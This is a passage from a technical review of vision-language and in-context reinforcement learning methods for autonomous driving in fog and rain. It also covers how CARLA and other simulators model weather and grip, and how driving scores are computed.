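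*LeapVAD* (2025), by Yukai Ma and colleagues, extends this approach to camera images. A slower model reasons through situations, reviews accidents and fills the memory. A smaller, faster model makes the driving decisions, using retrieved cases as examples.

| System | Who supplies the examples | Expert demonstrations? | Driving compared in clear and bad weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Human drivers and annotators | Yes | No |
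| RAG-Driver | Human drivers and annotators | Yes | No |
| DiLu | People at first, then the system's own drives | Only at the start | No, the simulator has no weather |
| LeapVAD | The slower model, from the system's own drives | Mostly not | No |

Khurram and colleagues criticise existing prompt-driven methods for needing expert examples. This is true of Dolphins and RAG-Driver, but DiLu needs an expert only at the start and then learns from its own crashes. The need for experts is therefore a weaker argument for a new method than weather, on which none of these four systems was tested separately.

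Retrieval could also fail in fog in a way these tests wouldn't reveal, because a search for similar scenes has no built-in way to pick out the similarities that matter. At the foggy junction, it might return a sunny drive on the same road with a vehicle the same distance behind, in which the driver changed lanes safely because the road was dry and the view was clear. Or it might return a foggy drive on an empty road. Both examples would be real drives by competent drivers, but copying either driver's action could cause a crash.

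A language model can also give instructions to a separate driving model. In *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a VLM writes an instruction based on the scene, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction", and a VLA turns it into a path. This allows much finer control than a choice between five actions. On a closed-loop CARLA benchmark, SteerVLA beat the previous best driving score by 4.8 points, and by 8.0 points in a group of rare situations such as an accident blocking the lane. The team fine-tuned both models on expert drives to which another VLM had added detailed descriptions, so these gains didn't come from prompting alone. An instruction like "leave more room, the road is slippery" would probably work only if the VLA had learned to follow similar ones.

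### One decision, three ways of prompting

Khurram and colleagues compare their method with chain-of-thought, Best-of-N and Self-Refine, which are general ways to get better answers from a language model without changing its weights. A single decision at the foggy junction shows how they differ.

The prompt describes the same situation as before, in fog and on a wet road. The car is driving at 50 km/h, a vehicle in the left lane is 20 metres behind it at 70 km/h, and the junction is 200 metres ahead. The model picks one of the five actions, such as holding the car's speed or moving into the left lane.

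With chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It might work out that the other vehicle will catch up in 3.6 seconds, before the car can finish changing lanes. If the car holds its speed, the other vehicle will have passed after about five seconds, and the car will still have about 130 metres before the junction. The model would then answer "hold speed" and plan to move left afterwards.

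In Best-of-N, the model answers the same prompt $N$ times, a score is given to each answer, and the highest score wins. Khurram and colleagues used three answers. Suppose the model proposes changing left, holding speed and decelerating, with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The car holds its speed. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

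For $p = 0.6$ and $N = 3$, this is about 94%. The car benefits only if the right answer also gets the highest score.

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has the model criticise and revise its own answer. It might propose moving to the left lane, reject this because the other vehicle will arrive before the manoeuvre is complete, and decide to hold its speed instead. The process stops if the next round of criticism leads to the same decision. The rounds run one after another, and the car keeps moving while they do.

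None of the three methods uses feedback measured on the road. The reasoning, the scores and the criticism all come before the car moves, and all depend on the same description. If fog again causes the perception system to place the other vehicle 35 metres behind, all three methods can choose a left lane change, and agreement between repeated answers only makes the mistake look more certain. A new prompt one second later may correct the distance, but it doesn't include the result of the last decision. In-context reinforcement learning is meant to provide that feedback by adding rewards for past decisions.

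### Letting the language model set the limits

*VLM-CASE* uses the VLM more narrowly. Every two seconds, the VLM uses the front camera image to label the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), the time of day and the artificial lighting. A fixed table turns these labels into a friction coefficient $\mu$ and a visibility score $o$ between 0 and 1. A conventional controller then drives within limits calculated from the two numbers.

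The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Twenty times a second, it calculates how the car would move under different steering and acceleration commands, chooses the best sequence that stays within the limits, and carries out the first step. This is a dual-system design by Hu and colleagues' definition, but the VLM here never proposes a manoeuvre.

The first limit concerns grip:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

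Here $a_x$ is the car's acceleration or braking and $a_y$ is its sideways acceleration in a curve. With the friction of 0.2 that the team used for snow, their combined magnitude can't exceed about 2 metres per second squared. A car that needs 1.5 to follow a curve can brake at only about 1.3, so the controller slows down before the curve.

The second limit is the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

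$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{a}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + \bar{a}\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L} + (d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o)^{\alpha}$$

The first four terms come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance under worst-case assumptions. The car travels at speed $v$ and may keep accelerating at $\bar{a}$ during a response time $\rho$. It then brakes at $b$, the lower of $\mu g$ and the limit of its brakes. The vehicle ahead brakes from speed $v_L$ at $b_L$. The last term adds distance in poor visibility, with constants $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$. A third limit keeps the car within its lane, so the system as tested can't change lanes.

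A prompt alone wasn't enough to get reliable labels. The unmodified VLM, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, got the road surface right in 84% of the test images, but the weather in only 57% and all four labels in 43%. The team therefore fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After training on 8,448 images from CARLA, it got all four labels right in 98% of cases. The test images came from the same simulator and set of conditions as the training images, so accuracy on real roads could be much lower.

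In the hardest closed-loop test, a vehicle ahead braked sharply to a stop. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18 in each condition. "Fixed limits" means the controller always assumed a dry road and a clear view.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, heavy rain at night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC without these limits | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| VLM-MPC, where a VLM adjusts the target speed and following distance | 18 | 14 | 9 |
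| Fixed limits | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Limits adapted to visibility only | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Limits adapted to friction only | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Limits adapted to both (VLM-CASE-MPC) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Adapting to friction made a large difference on snow. Without a vehicle ahead, it also raised the number of completed runs from 6 of 18 to all 18, because the car slowed down for curves. The team concludes that the two adaptations complement each other, but the evidence for visibility adaptation is weak. It prevented only one failure in 18 wet runs, though it did let the car brake more gently. On the wet road, the lowest time to conflict averaged 4.6 seconds with visibility adaptation alone and 2.9 seconds with friction adaptation alone.

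The full controller's 54 successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. That figure treats the runs as independent, but they are three repetitions of 18 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher.

Fog appeared only in an easier test, where the car followed a vehicle moving at constant speed. Every controller completed every run. VLM-CASE-MPC kept an average gap of 41 metres in fog and 24 in clear daylight, but the vehicle ahead never braked suddenly, so the test can't show whether 41 metres would be enough if it did.

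Because the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, even a moderate loss of visibility adds a relatively large extra distance, not the small margin the team describes. On a clear, well-lit night, with a visibility score of 0.83, the car added about 15 metres, compared with 24 on an unlit night. This errs on the side of caution but slows traffic.

### Stopping distance

The prompt "It is foggy and the road is wet" describes the type of danger, which a language model can link to slower driving and longer gaps, but it doesn't include the distance this particular car now needs to stop.

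In CARLA, the team could calibrate one friction value for each label to match what the simulated car experiences. Friction on a real wet road varies with the asphalt, the depth of the water and the tyres, and much of that isn't visible in a camera image. If the table lists 0.4 but the true friction is 0.3, the controller calculates that the car can stop from 50 km/h in 25 metres, when it needs 33. Safety rules that hold at the table's friction value then fail on the real road. The label "dense fog" is also coarse, and could cover visibilities of both 50 and 150 metres.

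A prompt could include the stopping distance, but the car would first have to measure it. According to *VLM-CASE*, methods that estimate grip from wheel slip and similar signals are accurate only once the tyres are under enough load, and they describe the road already beneath the car. Normal braking, at 3 metres per second squared, shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.31. The car would slow down in the same way on roads with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7, although an emergency stop would be far shorter on the road with more grip.

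## Learning from rewards in the prompt: in-context reinforcement learning

After a minute of driving in fog, a car has a record of what it did and how well each decision turned out. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) lets a model use this information, which is missing from any description of the weather.

### The policy and its context

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds a reward $R$ for every step to the states, actions and transition probabilities $T$ introduced earlier. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a drive through a junction. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over an episode of $N$ steps:

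$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right]$$

The total reward matters because the reward for one step can be misleading. A car that moves into the left lane may earn a high reward for the first second and a very low one three seconds later.

If the car knew $T$ and the rewards, and could observe the full state, its history would be no use to it, because in an MDP the future depends only on the current state and the actions still to come. In new weather it doesn't know them, and the history is its evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this evidence to change the weights $\theta$. ICRL keeps the weights fixed and gives the policy a second input, the context $C_t$:

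$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(S_t, C_t), \qquad C_t = \big((S_i, A_i, R_{i+1}, d_{i+1})\big)_{i=0}^{t-1}$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a set of probabilities, and $d$ marks the end of an episode. The context also covers earlier episodes, as Khurram and colleagues point out. The full procedure is a short loop:

1. Copy the experience buffer into the prompt and add the task and the current situation.
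2. Let the model choose an action.
3. Carry out the action and obtain the reward.
4. Append the situation, the action and the reward to the buffer, with a marker if the episode has ended.
5. Return to step 1.

Only the buffer changes. If someone deletes it, the model behaves as it did before the first round.

### Four rounds in fog

Suppose a car repeatedly drives a stretch of wet road in dense fog, at either 50 or 30 km/h. The reward is the speed divided by 50, minus 1 if the car has to brake hard for a slower vehicle. A drive at 50 km/h earns 1 if the road is empty and 0 if the car has to brake hard. At 30 km/h the car needs only about 17 metres to react and stop, compared with 39 metres at 50 km/h, so we assume it never has to brake hard and always earns 0.6.

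| Round | Past rounds in the prompt | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50 km/h | 0 |
| 2 | 50 km/h earned 0 | 30 km/h | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50 km/h earned 0, 30 km/h earned 0.6 | 50 km/h | 0 |
| 4 | 50 km/h earned 0, 30 km/h earned 0.6, 50 km/h earned 0 | 30 km/h | 0.6 |

In round 1 the model has no rewards to learn from, so it chooses the speed that suits clear weather. In round 3 it tries 50 km/h again, because a single bad result may have been bad luck. By round 4 the faster speed has failed twice, and the model should choose 30 km/h.

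Four rounds are still weak evidence. If a slow vehicle appears with probability $q$, driving at 50 km/h earns an average reward of $1 - q$, so the slower speed is better only when $q$ is above 0.4. With $q = 0.5$, the first two drives at 50 km/h would both go well a quarter of the time, and the rewards in the prompt would then make the wrong speed look better.

A language model might also choose 30 km/h from general knowledge, and so be right in round 4 without having learned anything from the rewards. Swapping the rewards in the prompt would test this, because a model that learns from them should then prefer 50 km/h.

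### Models trained to learn from rewards

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn in this way. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many small tasks and saved each complete learning history, from clumsy first attempts to good play. Then they trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

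$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $h$ is the history so far and $o$ is the current observation. The actions in these records improve over time, so the transformer can predict them well only if it learns how past rewards should change the next action.

In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible goal in a 9×9 grid. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and it had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations in training. It improved over repeated attempts at both tasks, and in a 3D maze where it received only images. It reached near-optimal results only when its prompt was long enough to hold two to four episodes.

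The team also trained a transformer on expert play alone, and it failed to learn from its rewards in most of the tasks. This matters for driving because most recordings show competent drivers. These recordings contain few examples of someone trying a bad action, getting a poor result and doing better next time.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action in a given state from a set of past interactions with the task. It doesn't need learning histories. On problems with five options and noisy rewards, DPT did as well as algorithms designed for such problems. In a 10×10 version of the dark room, with goals that were new to it, DPT earned 61.5 using records of random movement that had earned an average total of 1.1. The training method calls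 for the best action for every example, but results were only slightly worse when the team used actions from another trained agent instead.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a slightly modified DPT performs posterior sampling. This method assigns a probability to every possible task, updates the probabilities after each result, draws one task at random and acts as if it were the true one. In the fog example, the tasks might be "slow vehicles are common" and "slow vehicles are rare", and each hard braking would make the first more probable. The theory limits the regret, which is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy:

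$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \tilde{O}\big(\mathcal{C}\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\big)$$

$H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square root of $K$, so the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks with practice. $\mathcal{C}$ is the largest ratio of a task's probability in use to its probability in training. But for a kind of fog that never occurred in training, this ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even though unfamiliar weather is the main reason for wanting a car to adapt.

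### How fixed weights can carry out a learning algorithm

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) presents a broader theory of this kind of training that includes DPT as a special case. It also constructs a set of weights that would make a transformer carry out a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wang, Blaser and colleagues object that this construction is overly complicated and that nobody has shown that training produces it.

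They studied temporal difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value $V$ of a state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. In its simplest form, it corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the old estimate, the estimate rises. Wang and colleagues found weights that make each layer of a simplified transformer perform one such update on the whole context, so a 15-layer model makes 15 updates in a single pass. When they trained transformers on random tasks only to estimate values well, the learned weights had the same form.

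TD learning estimates how good an agent's current policy is but doesn't improve it. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) proved that one simplified attention block can carry out SARSA and actor-critic, two standard algorithms that improve a policy. They also proved that training reaches suitable weights if it starts close enough to them and the practice tasks are varied enough. During training, the transformer copies the updates of a conventional algorithm. In use, it outputs new parameters, which a separate program uses to choose actions and collect the next trajectory.

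These proofs show that attention can carry out reinforcement learning in simplified transformers whose prompts contain neatly arranged numbers. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model does the same when its prompt describes a foggy road in words.

### General language models

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested language models with no specific training in learning from rewards in the prompt. They put every previous attempt at a task into the prompt with its reward. In one version, the instructions alternately asked for a completely different answer and for the best answer the model could produce.

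One test was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 proposed the solutions and scored each step from 0 to 3. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, it added 9 and 10 to get 19, then subtracted 13 to get 6, and received 3 for each step. It then added the remaining 4 and 6, and received 0. The model can solve the problem on its next attempt by keeping the first two steps and multiplying 4 by 6.

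After 50 attempts, the alternating version had solved 90% of 100 problems, compared with 49% for Best-of-N and 47% for Self-Refine. These figures count a problem as solved if any of the attempts was correct. That is reasonable for comparing puzzle solvers, but not driving policies, because a car can't undo its failed attempts.

ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, is somewhat closer to driving because it requires many actions in a row and the simulation supplies the rewards. The alternating version had a much smaller advantage here. The best total reward reached by the last attempt averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine.

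*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 500 million to about 70 billion parameters (weights) on bandit tasks, where each episode is a single decision. In one task, a model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories without a list of the categories. After each answer, it was told only whether the answer was right or wrong. Models of all sizes improved, but the larger ones reached higher accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy over 10,000 messages. It reached 86.2% when the prompt held as many correct examples as would fit.

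The learning worked best when the prompt contained no failures. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with different kinds of feedback. Each stored example had a 10% chance of appearing in a given prompt.

| Feedback in the prompt | 77 bank categories | 150 general categories |
|---|---|---|
| No past examples (start) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Past answers without rewards | 30.8 | 38.8 |
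| Right and wrong answers, rewards reversed | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Right and wrong answers | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Right answers only | 66.0 | 81.4 |

In the detailed figures from Monea and colleagues, accuracy on the 150 categories rose by 20 points even with reversed rewards. Part of the improvement must therefore come from seeing examples of the task, though correct rewards add much more. The 20-point rise doesn't quite support their description of the gains without rewards, or with reversed ones, as negligible.

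Leaving out failures would be a drawback for driving. In the four-round example, it would delete both hard brakings and keep only the drive at 30 km/h. The model might still copy that drive, but the prompt would contain no evidence against driving at 50 km/h. Song and colleagues kept failed attempts in the prompt and still saw improvement, perhaps because their models were newer or because a score for each step is more informative than "wrong". The models in the table date from 2024, and current ones may learn better from mistakes.

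### Exploration and sudden drops

A model that always repeats its best choice so far may never discover a better one. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on simple problems with a few options and unknown rewards. Monea and colleagues describe the results as mostly negative and say the one prompting strategy that worked can't be extended beyond such simple problems.

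The usual remedy is to make the model's answers more random. Monea and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely answers more often. This helped it find new correct answers, but accuracy sometimes dropped sharply before recovering. Learning was steadier when they instead put a random selection of past successes into each prompt. Song and colleagues told the model to explore, but their method did about as well when they asked only for the best answer each time. The past attempts and rewards may therefore matter more than the instruction.

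These remedies suit a program that sorts messages, but they are riskier in a car. Random exploration may make the car change lanes at random, and its performance could drop briefly while it is beside a truck. Selecting past examples at random can also leave out the one foggy lane change that resembles the current situation.

### Learning or recall?

A growing prompt may only help a language model recognise a task it already knows how to solve, rather than learn a new one. Khurram and colleagues reject this explanation, citing a test by Laskin and colleagues. In training, the odd-numbered options out of ten usually gave the rewards. The transformer still learned to choose the even-numbered options when the test rewarded those instead, so it was not relying on a memorised preference for odd numbers. But that transformer had been trained on learning histories, so the result is only weak evidence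 about the general language model that Khurram and colleagues use as a driver.

Monea and colleagues ran a more relevant test, replacing the category names with meaningless labels so that a model couldn't guess the right one from its general knowledge. Llama's accuracy on the 150 categories rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Without rewards, it didn't improve at all. Llama must therefore have learned something from the rewards, though its accuracy was far lower than with meaningful names.

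Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers had appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could hardly have recalled their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the answer contained. After 200 rounds this share reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent answers reached 0.44. The measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer answers may explain part of the gain.

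The team also studied Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the units that weigh the parts of the prompt against each other, during a writing task. They randomly assigned high and low rewards to past answers and measured how much each head used those answers. In 29% of the heads, this use depended on the reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The reward therefore affects how the model processes past answers, but this doesn't show that the effect improves its new ones.

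General language models can thus learn something from rewards. But if a model drove better in fog, recall would be a much more plausible explanation than it is in these tests, because it is common knowledge that you should slow down when you can't see. The tests used meaningless labels, so there was no prior knowledge of what they stood for to recall.

### Long histories

The prompt grows with every decision. The Llama and Qwen models in the bandit tests accepted up to 128,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). If a car makes one decision per second and each entry takes 250 tokens, the prompt reaches that limit in about eight and a half minutes. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepts a million tokens, enough for a little over an hour.

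The simplest solution is to delete the oldest entries, but this can also delete what the model has learned. Song and colleagues got worse results when they kept only the last three attempts. Keeping everything can also hurt performance. On the writing task, Self-Refine's scores stopped rising and then fell, which Song and colleagues attribute to its growing context.

The random selection that made learning steadier also increases computing time. A model can reuse most of its earlier calculations if each new entry goes at the end of the prompt, but not if every prompt is different. Monea and colleagues developed an approximation that keeps a few prompts and extends them, which cut the number of tokens to process by a factor of about 100. It worked with Llama, but a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, began to give the same answer to everything and needed many more stored prompts to recover.

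### Rewards the model gives itself

GPT-4.1 improved at the Game of 24 by using its own scores. Song and colleagues explain this with the common view that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but they expect self-assigned rewards to have a lower ceiling than external ones. The game suits self-assessment particularly well because the prompt contains everything needed to judge a step. For example, if 4 and 6 remain, it is easy to check whether they can still make 24.

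In fog, a driving model lacks some of the information it needs to judge its own decisions. If it has no information about a vehicle in the left lane, it may move into that lane and then give the decision a high score for safety. The next prompt lists the lane change with a good reward, which makes the same mistake more likely. The score can't correct the action because both are based on the same incomplete information. The model built by Khurram and colleagues also assigns its own rewards.

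A reward measured after the action, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, contains new information. It is less reliable in fog because the car measures the gap with sensors that the fog has degraded. But the other vehicle is easier to detect when it is close, so the measurement may reveal a danger that the model missed when it chose the action.

### The first drive in fog

When a car enters new weather, its buffer contains no rewards from that weather. Lee and colleagues say DPT's first predictions in a new task are uncertain for this reason. A buffer full of sunny drives could be worse than an empty one, since it would show good rewards for driving at 50 km/h, which may be too fast for the new weather.

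Learning can also take many mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,274 of 10,000 bank messages wrongly on the way to 72.2% accuracy. Even on the easiest task, with six categories, it was wrong 1,181 times out of 5,000. A driving model starts with far more relevant knowledge, so these numbers don't predict how many mistakes it would make. But its mistakes could cause collisions, which are harder to correct than a wrong answer to a bank customer.

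Crashes are also too rare for a model to learn about them from a few trajectories. Suppose driving at 50 km/h in a certain fog causes a crash on one in every 1,000 stretches of road. After 20 stretches, there is a 98% chance the car hasn't crashed. Its buffer then contains 20 good rewards for a speed that would cause many crashes across a large fleet. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't help, because the penalty enters the prompt only after a crash.

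Penalising near misses would provide earlier warnings. If the car has to brake hard on one stretch in ten, 20 stretches will include at least one hard brake 88% of the time. A low time to conflict can serve the same purpose. However, the car has to detect near misses, and the penalty has to outweigh the time saved by driving faster.

A developer could also fill the buffer before the first foggy drive. Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer improved faster when its prompt began with records of a better policy. Those records could come from careful human drivers, but that would bring back the need for experts. Simulator records would help only if the simulated fog and wet roads resembled real ones. A conventional controller could instead restrict the model to safe speeds and distances, as in *VLM-CASE*, and let it explore within those limits, if the controller's estimates of grip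 and visibility are good.

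## How driving simulators reproduce weather and score a drive

A simulator is useful for practice or testing in bad weather only if its fog and wet roads resemble real ones. Most of the closed-loop tests described so far ran in CARLA, where the standard rain and fog settings change the camera image but, according to the documentation, not the tyres' grip.

### One time step

A simulator divides a drive into short steps. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark in which VLMs drive through 100 scenarios, uses steps of 0.05 seconds. Four things happen as the drive moves forward:

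1. A traffic program called SUMO moves the surrounding vehicles.
2. CARLA renders the images, here a view from the front of the car and an overhead view of the route.
3. The VLM answers with a steering value and a target speed.
4. A controller turns the answer into steering, throttle and brake commands, and a physics engine calculates how the car moves.

The VLM's decisions take effect four times per second, so each one covers five steps. If $e$ is the target speed minus the current speed, in metres per second, the controller sets

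$$\text{throttle} = \min(0.85,\; 0.25 + 0.22\,e) \quad \text{if } e \ge 0$$

$$\text{brake} = \min(0.85,\; 0.30\,|e|) \quad \text{if } e < 0$$

When a car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second and its target speed is 12, the controller sets the brake to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives the same command on dry and wet roads. The physics engine then calculates how quickly the car slows down, using the friction the experimenter has set.

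The prompt also includes the car's speed, the remaining distance and the next points on the route, all as exact numbers from the simulator. Fog in the camera image doesn't affect these numbers, so a VLM in this set-up might follow the road even if it couldn't find any lane markings.

### CARLA's weather settings

CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.10 defines ten weather settings and states that they affect only the colour camera, not the other sensors or the vehicles' physics.

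| Setting | Effect on the camera image |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | Clear to fully overcast sky |
| Precipitation | Amount of falling rain |
| Precipitation deposits | Puddles, up to a road completely covered in water |
| Wetness | How wet surfaces look |
| Wind intensity | Slant of the rain and movement of the leaves |
| Sun azimuth and sun altitude | Direction and height of the sun, from midday to midnight |
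| Fog density | Thickness of the fog, from 0 to 100 |
| Fog distance | Distance from the camera at which the fog begins |
| Fog falloff | How closely the fog hugs the ground |

The weather settings are independent. Increasing the precipitation doesn't create puddles or make the road look wet, so changing it alone produces rain falling on a dry-looking street. Puddles always form in the same places, so a policy trained on these maps could memorise their locations instead of learning to recognise water.

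The fog scale has no unit, so "density 50" doesn't correspond to a known visibility. An experimenter could measure the visibility at each setting by placing a black object at different distances and finding where its contrast with the fog drops to 2%. Without this measurement, readers can't tell whether two studies with different fog settings, or a study and a weather report, describe similar conditions.

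A newer version of CARLA lists 14 weather settings in its code. It adds a dust storm and three values for how the air scatters light, but still has no setting for snow. CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, from 2026, also controls moonlight, cloud brightness and when the street lamps switch on. Some of these choices are for appearance. For example, the moon is almost four times its real width because that "reads better on screen".

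### Grip and the other sensors

CARLA sets tyre friction for each wheel, separately from the weather. Users have been able to change it during a simulation since *Release 0.9.4* (2019). The example in CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* sets it to 2.0 for the front wheels and 3.0 for the rear. These can't be ordinary friction coefficients, because a car with a coefficient of 2.0 would stop from 50 km/h in about five metres. To simulate a wet road, an experimenter therefore has to adjust the value until the car's braking distance is right, much as *VLM-CASE* calibrated a friction value for each road surface.

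If nobody does this, "heavy rain" in version 0.9.10 changes how the road looks but leaves its grip the same as in dry weather. A policy that leaves more room on wet roads then has no braking advantage over one that ignores the wet surface. Users of newer versions can check whether rain affects grip by braking hard from the same speed in clear weather and in heavy rain, then comparing the stopping distances.

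Lidar has its own settings for poor conditions. In CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the intensity of a returning signal depends on an attenuation coefficient $a$ and the distance $d$:

$$\frac{I}{I_0} = e^{-a d}$$

The default for $a$ is 0.004 per metre, which leaves 85% of the signal at 40 metres. To match the earlier example of fog with 50 metres of visibility, $a$ would have to be about 0.156, or 39 times the default, because the fog weakens the laser light on the way out and back.

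Besides raising $a$, the experimenter has to raise the probability that CARLA deletes weak points. By default, this probability is only 40% even for a point with zero intensity. Another setting removes 45% of all points regardless of intensity, so about a third of the points from an invisible object would remain. Even with both changes, the simulated laser registers only solid objects, so it doesn't produce the false points that droplets cause in empty air.

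CARLA's radar has no weather setting, which is a smaller error because fog hardly affects real radar. In a CARLA fog test with otherwise default settings, the camera image gets worse while the lidar and radar work as they do in sunshine. A policy that combines all three will look safer than it would be in fog that also impairs its lidar.

### Other kinds of simulated test

CARLA's streets and cars are computer models that look artificial. HUGSIM, which Hongyu Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead rebuilds real streets from recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique Lin and colleagues used to test UniAD. As the policy drives, HUGSIM generates the view from the car's new position. Other vehicles can replay their recorded movements, react to the car, or be programmed to get in its way.

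A rebuilt street has the weather of the day it was recorded. Adding fog is fairly easy because the reconstruction includes distances, so a program can apply the fog formula to every pixel. Rain is harder because a wet road reflects different things as the car moves, and a reconstruction from dry footage doesn't contain those reflections. The car also follows a simple geometric model that has no tyre slip.

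NAVSIM, by Daniel Dauner and colleagues (2024), needs no image generator because a policy receives real recorded images only once, then plans a path for the next four seconds. The program moves the car along that path and the other road users along their recorded ones, and scores the result. Since the policy never receives images showing the result of its plan, NAVSIM can't detect errors that build up over several decisions. Its weather comes from the recordings, and its simple vehicle model ignores friction.

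A video model can generate the camera images. In DriveArena, which Xuemeng Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a traffic simulator determines where the vehicles are, and an image generator draws the scene from this layout. Developers can request rain in the text prompt, so this method offers a wider choice of weather than the other tests. But the model only makes the rain look plausible and doesn't calculate visibility through it. A distant car may disappear because of the fog or because the generator left it out, and the test counts any resulting error against the policy in both cases. *DriveE2E* describes both generated and reconstructed views as still insufficient for closed-loop evaluation, though it also offers a competing benchmark.

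The simplest method is to add fog, rain or snow to recorded images with a program, as in the two studies of UniAD. This takes little computation and keeps the scene otherwise identical, but the test is open-loop, so the policy's actions don't change the images it sees next.

| Test | Can the experimenter change the weather? | Does the car affect what it sees next? | Does rain reduce grip? |
|---|---|---|---|
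| CARLA | Yes, for the camera | Yes | Only if the experimenter sets it |
| HUGSIM | Only by editing the images | Yes | No |
| NAVSIM | Only by editing the images | No | No |
| Generated video | Yes, by prompt | Yes | Not through the images |
| Corrupted recordings | Yes | No | No |

Tests based on recordings from a single car also leave out vehicles that were hidden from that car, even if the tested policy takes a different path and should meet them. To avoid this, *DriveE2E* recorded traffic with cameras mounted high above 15 intersections in Beijing and built 800 scenarios from more than 100 hours of video. Deleting the road users that the test car's cameras couldn't see raised VAD's driving score from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, but slightly lowered that of a third policy, TCP. The effect is modest, but a car's cameras would miss more vehicles in fog.

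### Scoring a drive

Route completion ($RC$) is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. The driving score multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction, then averages over $n$ routes:

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

On the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies, the penalty multiplier $p$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route scores 60, which is higher than the 50 for a car that stops safely halfway because it can't see in the fog.

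The product is also lower on longer routes, even at the same collision rate. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 60 on a one-kilometre route but only 0.6 on a ten-kilometre route. If it stopped after two kilometres of the longer route, it would score 7.2.

The program calculates the driving score for each route and then averages the results, so multiplying average route completion by the average infraction score doesn't give the final score. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of adding a collision detector to TransFuser++. Average route completion rose by 6.6% and the average infraction score by 19.2%. Multiplying the two would suggest a gain of 27%, but the driving score rose by only 14.1%. A drive with no infractions adds little to the score if it ends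 early. Koran and colleagues also point out that many timeouts and blocked cars result from an earlier collision, so a single mistake can lower the score several times.

The success rate is stricter:

$$SR = \frac{\text{routes finished in time, without a collision or traffic violation}}{\text{all routes}}$$

Here, a drive fails if the car crashes or arrives late. *DriveHierarchy* multiplies completion and safety by an efficiency score, which drops if the car drives more slowly than the reference speed for the route. Both measures can penalise a policy for slowing down in fog unless the experimenter extends the time limit and lowers the reference speed for bad weather.

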